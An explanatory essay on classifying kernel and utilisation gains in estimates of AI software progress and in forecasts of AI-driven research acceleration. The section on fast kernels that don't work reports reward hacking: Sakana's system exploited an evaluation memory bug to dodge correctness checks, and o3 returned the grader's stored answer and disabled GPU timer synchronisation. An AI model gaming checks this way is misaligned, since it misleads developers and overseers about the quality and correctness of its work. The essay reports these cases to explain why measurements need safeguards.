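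Amodei published no calculation and called the number a guess, so Byrnes has to infer how Amodei reached it, and he says he is still confused about it. His argument is a good reason not to multiply the fourfold figure by growth in operations, but it doesn't show that Amodei did so. If the figure includes hardware that improves 1.3-fold a year and utilisation that improves 1.1-fold, methods and data account for the remaining factor of about 2.8, which is well within the range of the estimates that count only operations.

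### The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2

Byrnes tests his account on nanochat, a later project by Andrej Karpathy that matches the original GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. Seven years later, training nanochat took three hours on eight H100s and cost $73, about 600 times less. Chip-hours fell 224-fold, from 5,376 to 24, and the rest of the saving comes from a lower price per chip-hour.

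Byrnes suggests a rough split of the 600:

| Cause | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lower hardware costs | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Low-level optimisations | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

The hardware factor is a general trend of 30% a year extended over seven years, and Byrnes presents the others as numbers that would fit, so none of these factors is a measurement of nanochat. He gives data a large share because nanochat trained on carefully selected educational text, while GPT-2 trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to.

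If the optimisations count as software, software improved 100-fold (5 × 2.5 × 8), or 1.93-fold a year, and explains 72% of the fall on a log scale. If they count as hardware, software improved 40-fold, or 1.69-fold a year, and explains 58%. Hardware's improvement then rises from 6-fold to 15-fold, or from 1.29-fold to 1.47-fold a year. The choice matters more for hardware here because hardware had the smaller factor.

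Whether data counts as software makes a bigger difference to the figure. If software means only learning algorithms, the gain is a factor of 5, or 12.5 with the optimisations. Including data raises these factors to 40 and 100, so the same project's software gain ranges from 5 to 100 depending on the definition.

An experiment from later in 2026, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), provides a partial check. Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ operations each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the operations needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by 3.7. The product, 44, is close to Byrnes's 40 for the same two causes, though he attributed a smaller share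 to data.

Their method counts operations, so faster kernels don't affect it. If hardware contributed a factor of 6 to the 600-fold gain, and methods and data a factor of 44, a factor of about 2.3 remains for low-level optimisation. That is near Byrnes's 2.5, but any error in the other factors changes this remainder. If hardware had become 12 times cheaper, for example, the remainder would be only about 1.1. Byrnes also notes that chips have become better suited to Transformers since 2019 in ways that peak speed doesn't fully show, and the remainder would also include that improvement.

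### When the assumed utilisation is wrong

A kernel's gain can also enter a software estimate meant to exclude it when analysts estimate a model's operations by multiplying chip-time by peak throughput and an assumed utilisation. In an early guide to this method, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues used default utilisations of 30% for language models and 40% for others. In its current guide, Epoch AI instead bases the figure on similar models from about the same time.

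Suppose an analyst compares two equally capable models, trained a year apart on H100s. The older one took 720,000 chip-hours at 30% utilisation, or 7.7 × 10²³ operations. The newer one needs a third as many operations and runs at 45%, so it takes 160,000 chip-hours. The analyst doesn't know about the better kernels and assumes 30% for both:

| | Chip-hours | Actual operations | Estimate at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
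| Older model | 720,000 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| Newer model | 160,000 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Measured gain | | 3× | 4.5× |

The analyst set out to measure the narrow kind of software progress, 3×, and got the broad kind, 4.5×, without any sign that something was wrong. In general:

measured gain = real gain × (actual growth in utilisation ÷ assumed growth in utilisation)

An error in assumed utilisation therefore distorts measured progress only if the percentage error differs between the two models. An analyst who assumes 40% utilisation for both when both ran at 30% overestimates each operation count by a third but still measures the right gain. The greatest risk is using a fixed default when utilisation has grown, because all of that growth is then counted as software progress.

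The analyst's estimate of compute growth would also be too low by the same factor, so multiplying the two estimates would give the right total but the wrong split. But anyone who multiplies the 4.5 by another source's correct count of operations counts utilisation twice, even though both sources nominally use the narrow definition.

If an analyst assumes 30% hardware utilization for a newer model that reached 50%, the top of Epoch AI's usual range, but uses the correct figure for the older model, they would overstate the gain in algorithmic efficiency 1.67-fold. The error is serious if the models are one year apart. Spread over six years, it adds about 9% a year.

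Mistakes about the number format can be larger. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single V100. Its developers didn't say which precision they used or whether they used the Tensor Cores, and these details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. The guide gives its "confident" compute estimates a 90% probability of being within a factor of three of the true value. The factor is ten for "likely" estimates and 31 for "speculative" ones.

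Another of the guide's methods estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, by comparison with models whose compute is known. This requires an assumption about how efficiently the model was trained, so using the estimates to measure training efficiency would be circular. Epoch AI labels these estimates and advises leaving them out of any analysis of how compute relates to benchmark scores.

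The errors can also make progress look too slow. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people often overestimate the compute used to train its models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If so, they have underrated Anthropic's methods. This is hard to turn into a correction for any one model, because the mistake could be in the chip count, the training time or the utilisation. McCandlish's ceiling of 10²⁶ operations also applies to most, but not all, of the models released in 2026, and another LessWrong user points out in a reply to backslashN that the largest ones may well have used more.

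### How much this matters next to other uncertainties

The gain from a new method can depend on how much compute the developer uses. This is a larger problem than errors in counting operations, and it would remain even if the count were perfect. Gundlach and colleagues studied it by comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, the design that language models commonly used before it. They trained small versions of both, with at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error and 29 times as many to reach a harder one.

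They then extrapolated to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 10²² operations. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data accounted for a further factor of 3.7. With smaller improvements included, the total was 3,360, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a log scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total might be only about 20.

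It is unclear what an annual rate of software progress means, because the rate can depend on how fast models grow and which older algorithm they are compared with. If developers adopted the Transformer once, invented nothing else, and kept training larger models, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM would grow every year, and a statistical study would record steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern models would appear to improve 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers.

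Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. It finds that efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. It adds that the gap could be larger, because Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed twofold gain, while other studies have found gains that grow with compute, such as a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations.

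The extrapolation is a weak point. Ho calls it heroic in the newsletter post for Epoch AI, because the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the scale that matters. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference in slope between the two designs by 25% either way, the total moved from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects it to be small in AI companies' own figures, because the companies probably measure progress every few months.

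If gains do depend on scale, faster kernels can raise even the narrow software figure. A laboratory that uses a 1.5-fold gain in utilisation to perform more operations reaches a scale where its existing methods have a bigger advantage over old ones. The 63% annual rate is based on compute growing 4.1-fold a year. On the same curve, 1.5 times as much compute would add about 15% to the measured advantage over an LSTM, even if nobody changed the algorithm and the analyst counted every operation correctly.

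The next table compares the main effects. Some apply every year and others only once, to a single comparison.

| Source of disagreement | Size |
|---|---|
| Where utilisation goes, at Epoch AI's estimated trend | 1.1× a year |
| Where optimisations go, in Byrnes's nanochat split | 1.14× a year (2.5× over seven years) |
| Assuming 30% utilisation when the newer model reached 50% | 1.67×, once |
| Unknown number format, as for MedBERT | Up to 4×, once |
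| Slope of the LSTM comparison, changed by 25% | Total progress of 1.75× to 2.6× a year |
| Ho's 80% range for software progress | 2× to 50× a year |

Over several years, the category chosen for low-level optimisation matters much less than the uncertainty about software progress as a whole. Moving a factor of 1.1 from one category to another would hardly affect an estimate that ranges from 2 to 50. The choice matters more over short periods, such as the year after a laboratory moves to new chips, when a change in utilisation or number format can contribute a factor of 1.5 or 2. It also matters more for hardware, because price-performance improves by only 30–40% a year and that rate is known much more precisely. An extra 10% a year would raise an annual hardware factor of 1.3 to 1.43 and shorten the doubling time from 32 months to 23.

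## What does the choice mean for forecasts of AI speeding up its own development?

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over much of AI research, and ask whether progress could then accelerate without any new chips. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but new code can run across a data centre the day it is finished. If AI systems improve the code, and the better code provides more AI systems or more capable ones to do research, each improvement could speed up the next. In a newsletter post for Epoch AI, Ho calls the extreme case a "software intelligence explosion".

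Faster kernels belong in this loop under either classification, because they need no new chips. A forecaster who counts them as hardware, then holds hardware fixed to estimate what software alone could do, leaves out a gain that AI researchers could make. Counting them as software and extending the trend also causes a problem, because utilisation can't rise past 100%.

### How forecasting models define software

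The usual model of the loop depends on the returns to software research. Ho explains that the returns are 1 if doubling all the research effort to date doubles compute efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples it. When the returns are above 1, each round of improvements brings the next one sooner and progress keeps accelerating, while below 1 progress slows down. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

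Compute efficiency here means capability per training operation, which excludes kernels. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote about such an explosion for the research group Forethought in 2025, pointed out that the estimates assume that software improves threefold a year. That figure comes from a study based on models' size and training data, so it excludes kernels too. Low-level optimisation counts as progress on a fixed stock of chips, but the numbers that forecasters put into the model mostly don't include it.

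Counting better kernels as software progress could move an estimate across the threshold. Suppose cumulative research effort doubles twice. Over the same period, better methods and data cut the number of operations needed by two-thirds, and better kernels raise utilisation from 30% to 45%.

| What counts as software | Gain | Doublings | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and data | 3× | 1.58 | 0.79 |
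| Methods, data and kernels | 4.5× | 2.17 | 1.08 |

Only the second row predicts an explosion, although both describe the same laboratory. The 0.79 is the only figure of the two that can last, because utilisation can't keep rising by half. If utilisation grew 1.1-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, kernels would add only 0.07 to returns calculated over one year. The definition therefore matters mainly when an estimate is already close to 1. Correcting the rate of software progress matters more, because Ho's preferred tenfold a year is 3.3 doublings instead of 1.6, which would roughly double the returns.

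Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* uses a larger model, in which better hardware means more FLOP per dollar and better software means more capability per FLOP. He forecasts how many AGIs (systems that can do virtually any cognitive task a person can) the world could run by comparing the FLOP/s available with the FLOP/s each one needs. A faster kernel raises the available FLOP/s if "available" means the operations chips actually perform.

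One of Davidson's rough calculations does use a realistic speed. He rents an A100 for a dollar an hour and assumes it performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about a third of its 16-bit peak. A standard estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so matching it would take ten A100s and cost $10 an hour. If better kernels raised utilisation to half of the peak, the cost would fall to about $6.40, which in this calculation looks the same as a fall in the price of hardware.

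*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has separate terms for the operations used in training, the operations used in experiments and an "algorithmic multiplier". A kernel that lets a laboratory perform more operations should raise the first two. But the compute figures are converted from dollars using guesses about chips, prices and utilisation. If those guesses leave out an improvement in utilisation, the operation counts are too low, and the resulting progress is counted in the multiplier instead.

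Whether a faster kernel counts as hardware or software progress matters less in a forecast of total effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts what would follow if progress became three times as fast, and defined this by the growth of effective compute. If a laboratory uses a better kernel to perform more training operations, effective compute rises whether the forecaster credits hardware or software. Even with this definition, some participants seem to have interpreted the question differently.

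### What a faster kernel speeds up

A better training method mainly makes training more efficient. Faster kernels can speed up training, the experiments researchers use to test ideas, and the AI workers who would do the research. If one improvement made all three 1.5 times as fast, the effect would be much like giving the laboratory 50% more chips.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that shows why this matters. Labour and experiment compute contribute equally to the discovery of better methods:

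rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Suppose AI workers do all the research. A kernel that makes only the workers 1.5 times as fast raises the rate of discovery by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22. If the experiments also run 1.5 times as fast, the rate rises by a factor of 1.5. Speeding up the workers alone gives less because they spend more of their time waiting for results.

The same kernel is seldom used for both training and generating text. Most of the arithmetic in training is compute-bound, while generating text is usually memory-bound. To generate each token of a single text in BF16, the chip reads two bytes per weight and does one multiplication and one addition with that weight. At one operation per byte, an H100 is limited to 3.35 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak. Generating 64 texts together uses each weight 64 times per read and raises the limit to about 22%. A laboratory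 with thousands of AI workers could batch their work this way, though each worker also needs its own KV cache. There may therefore be more room for improvement in running AI workers than in training them.

### How much room is left?

At 40% utilisation, faster code can speed up the same arithmetic in the same number format by at most a factor of 2.5. Even large matrix multiplications rarely get past 80–85% of an H100's peak, so a factor of about 2 is more realistic. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes doesn't believe low-level optimisation can bring a tenfold gain after two years, a hundredfold after four and a thousandfold after six, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number format can't use less than one bit.

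One objection is that the limit on gains from low-level code keeps rising. FlashAttention-2 used a much smaller share of the H100's peak than of the A100's, so engineers had much to improve on the new chip. Shorter number formats raise the peak itself, and new model designs need new kernels. This objection would have been right over the past decade, and someone who assumed in 2016 that low-level work was nearly finished would have missed a great deal of later progress.

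It is weaker when the question is what AI can do with a fixed stock of chips, because then there are no new chips to reopen the room. Engineers can still move work to a shorter format that the existing chips support, but only until they run out of formats:

| Chips in the data centre | Fastest format, compared with BF16 | Most that remains, from 40% utilisation in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP8, 2× | 5× |
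| B300 | FP4, 6× | 15× |

These are upper limits that no real run would reach, because some parts of a model need formats with more bits, as in NVIDIA's FP4 training run. A laboratory that trains in FP8 on H100s already has the extra factor of two.

New model designs are still possible on old chips, but they don't always raise the ceiling. If a new form of attention runs at 20% utilisation and an engineer brings it back to 40%, the design becomes practical, but the laboratory has only regained its earlier utilisation. A design such as DeepSeek's latent attention does more because it reduces the data the chip has to read, though most forecasters would count that as a better model anyway.

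Better kernels could supply only a small part of the progress in the largest forecasts. Ho puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%. The factor of 2.5 left for kernels is 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 8% of those five. Forethought's 2025 work likewise put the limits of software many orders of magnitude away, but that claim is about learning methods, and keeping the same circuits busier could not provide most of that progress.

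Faster kernels could help a little with another obstacle. If much software progress comes from methods whose advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips may struggle to make more progress. If the trend in the small-scale experiments that Ho cites held, getting 2.5 times as many operations from the same chips would raise the Transformer's advantage by nearly half, but the laboratory could make that gain only once.

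The ceiling argument implies a limit on low-level gains but gives little indication of how quickly AI could make them. Byrnes himself expects a sudden takeoff. He thinks people working on a machine-learning method soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, and he sees the history of language models as weak support for this. If a different kind of AI replaced language models, as he expects, it might also approach its ceiling quickly and be very capable by then.

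### Kernels written by AI

AI systems already write fast kernels, though the evidence in early 2025 was mixed. KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford researchers, gave models 250 pieces of PyTorch code and asked for faster replacements. The best models matched the speed of ordinary PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of the tasks. METR soon got much better results in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) by removing faulty tasks and building a simple agent that could test and revise its work. Its best model averaged a speed-up of 1.8 times. The difference suggests that models did poorly in the first test partly because they had little help.

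In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that proposes changes to code and keeps the ones that score well, had found a better way to divide up matrix multiplications in a kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. A 1% saving on a very large training run is a lot of money, but it would barely affect a forecast of AI speeding up its own development.

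Newer Claude models are much better at speeding up AI training code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test given to each new model before release, in which Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

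If the 52-fold speedup left the number of operations unchanged, the original code can't have used more than about 2% of the hardware's peak, since 52 times anything higher would exceed 100%. Claude may also have removed unnecessary operations. Either way, the result is good evidence that AI can optimise code, but poor evidence of how much faster a laboratory's main training run could become.

AMD's tests show how much the starting point matters. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared six combinations of agent and model on 44 tasks, all on AMD's MI300X chip. Each agent had an hour per task and instructions to try up to three versions. A separate program compiled the kernels, checked their output and timed them. AMD's agent, GEAKv3, came first in every category. AMD built both the test and GEAKv3, though it notes that GEAKv3 is a specialised system with several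 agents working in parallel, while its rivals were general coding agents.

The gains were largest for kernels in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, where GEAKv3 averaged 9.04 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.08. The next table compares GEAKv3's results with the others.

| Starting code | AI system | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Training code for a small model | Claude Mythos Preview | About 52× |
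| 20 HIP kernels | GEAKv3 | 9.04× |
| 20 Triton kernels | GEAKv3 | 2.75× |
| Four kernels in rocPRIM, an AMD library | GEAKv3 | 1.20× |
| Google's matrix multiplication kernel for Gemini | AlphaEvolve | 1.23× |

The two smallest gains are for code that engineers had already written for serious use. This fits the ceiling argument, but the comparison is rough. The library tasks were also harder because the agent had to find its way around a large body of code, and AlphaEvolve is the oldest system in the table. A 2026 model might improve Google's kernel more than AlphaEvolve did.

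How quickly AI finds the gains that exist may matter more for forecasts. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried to measure this in a pilot on one task. People had eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (code that gives an existing model further training), and were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. With Fable 5, they matched the eight-hour result of Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. The 1.8 measures the pace of the research, not how much faster the script ran.

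If AI reaches the ceiling in a week instead of a year, the laboratory has the faster code for an extra 51 weeks. It also loses less efficiency when it changes its chips or model design, because AI restores that efficiency sooner. AI can also keep chips in use by fixing other problems. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the problem to one debugging setting in about two hours, work that would normally take a person two or three days.

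### Fast kernels that don't work

Some of the most impressive claimed speed-ups have been false. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" that it said could make common operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside programmers tested its kernels and found that some gave wrong answers or ran slowly. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

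METR described a similar case that year in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. When asked to speed up a kernel, OpenAI's o3 found the correct answer that the grading program had already calculated and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish its queued kernels.

Such failures make published speed-ups too high, and the largest ones deserve the most suspicion. A claimed 100-fold speed-up over code that ran at 30% of the peak can't come from better utilisation alone. The agent must have changed the format, removed operations, or cheated.

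Younesian and colleagues guard against the simplest tricks by keeping the final timing outside the agent's control and checking several input sizes. Their checks still allow small differences from the reference, with a tolerance of 0.01 in one example and 0.05 for a mixture-of-experts kernel. An agent could use that margin to round more coarsely, which may do harm over a long training run even if it is harmless in a single step. The only full test is to train a model with the new kernel and compare it with one trained on the old code, which is expensive. If AI writes kernels faster than anyone can test them this way, testing could become the slow part of kernel development.

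### Would METR's measure at Anthropic register a faster kernel?

The most detailed public estimate of AI speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny summarises in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

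The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

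Like pretraining loss, AECI reflects a faster kernel only if Anthropic uses the saved time, for example to train more or run more experiments. The resulting gain then can't be separated within the index from one due to a better training method.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Whether this also rules out better kernels as a cause depends on how training compute is measured. If it's measured in operations performed, it already includes any extra operations that better kernels made possible, so kernels can't have contributed by enlarging the training runs. If it's measured in chip-hours or peak capacity, it doesn't include those extra operations, so kernels could have contributed in this way. Under either measure, kernels might have helped by speeding up experiments, which are separate from the final training run.

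Anthropic may have the data to settle this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received from Anthropic, which includes measurements of pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used in each. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, saying it could help other developers.

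Simple arithmetic suggests that kernels aren't the main cause. Suppose AECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which used to grow tenfold a year. To double AECI's pace, effective compute would have to grow a hundredfold a year, an extra factor of ten. A 1.5-fold gain from kernels would supply 18% of that extra factor on a log scale. Raising utilisation from 40% to 100% would supply 40%, but utilisation couldn't rise any further the following year.

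Kernels could matter more for estimates of how much AI helps researchers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, works backwards from that acceleration. If training compute grew at its usual rate, the discovery of better methods must have become two to three times as fast. Under the square-root formula, that requires four to nine times as much labour, and she suggests about ten after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. But if better kernels had also let researchers run 1.5 times as many experiments as the usual trend, the formula would require only 2.7 to six times as much labour before that allowance.

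Her figure of ten is close to the figure of about twelve that Anthropic's staff report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the twelve comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence. More concretely, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. The extra experiments increase demand for chips, so a kernel that reduces the chip time each experiment needs becomes more valuable as AI improves.

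### Projecting a gain that runs out

Faster research would also bring utilisation to its ceiling sooner. If utilisation grew 1.1-fold a year, it would take nearly ten years to go from 40% to 100%, so a forecaster looking three years ahead could reasonably ignore the limit. If AI made research ten times as fast, the same rise would take less than a year. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often fit a decade of progress into about a year, and that is enough progress for the limit to matter.

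How much it matters depends on the trend the forecaster starts from. Suppose methods and data improve threefold a year, and the forecaster projects ten years' worth of progress from 40% utilisation:

| Yearly gain in utilisation | Software rate, with utilisation included | Projected gain after ten years' worth | Gain if utilisation stops at 100% | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 3.3× | 153,000× | 148,000× | 1.04× |
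| 1.5× | 4.5× | 3.4 million× | 148,000× | 23× |

At the long-run trend, the error is trivial compared with the other uncertainties. The error in the second row is much more serious. A laboratory might raise utilisation by half in the year after it moves to new chips, and a forecaster who took the software rate from that year would overestimate the ten-year total by a factor of 23, equivalent to nearly three years of progress in methods and data.

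A forecaster can avoid this by projecting methods and data at their own rate and adding utilisation as a single gain with a maximum, such as 2.5 times if the number format stays the same or 5 times for a move from BF16 to FP8 on H100s. If the scenario includes new chips, the maximum can rise when they arrive. The rate for methods and data has to come from a measure that excludes kernels, or the forecast will count them twice.
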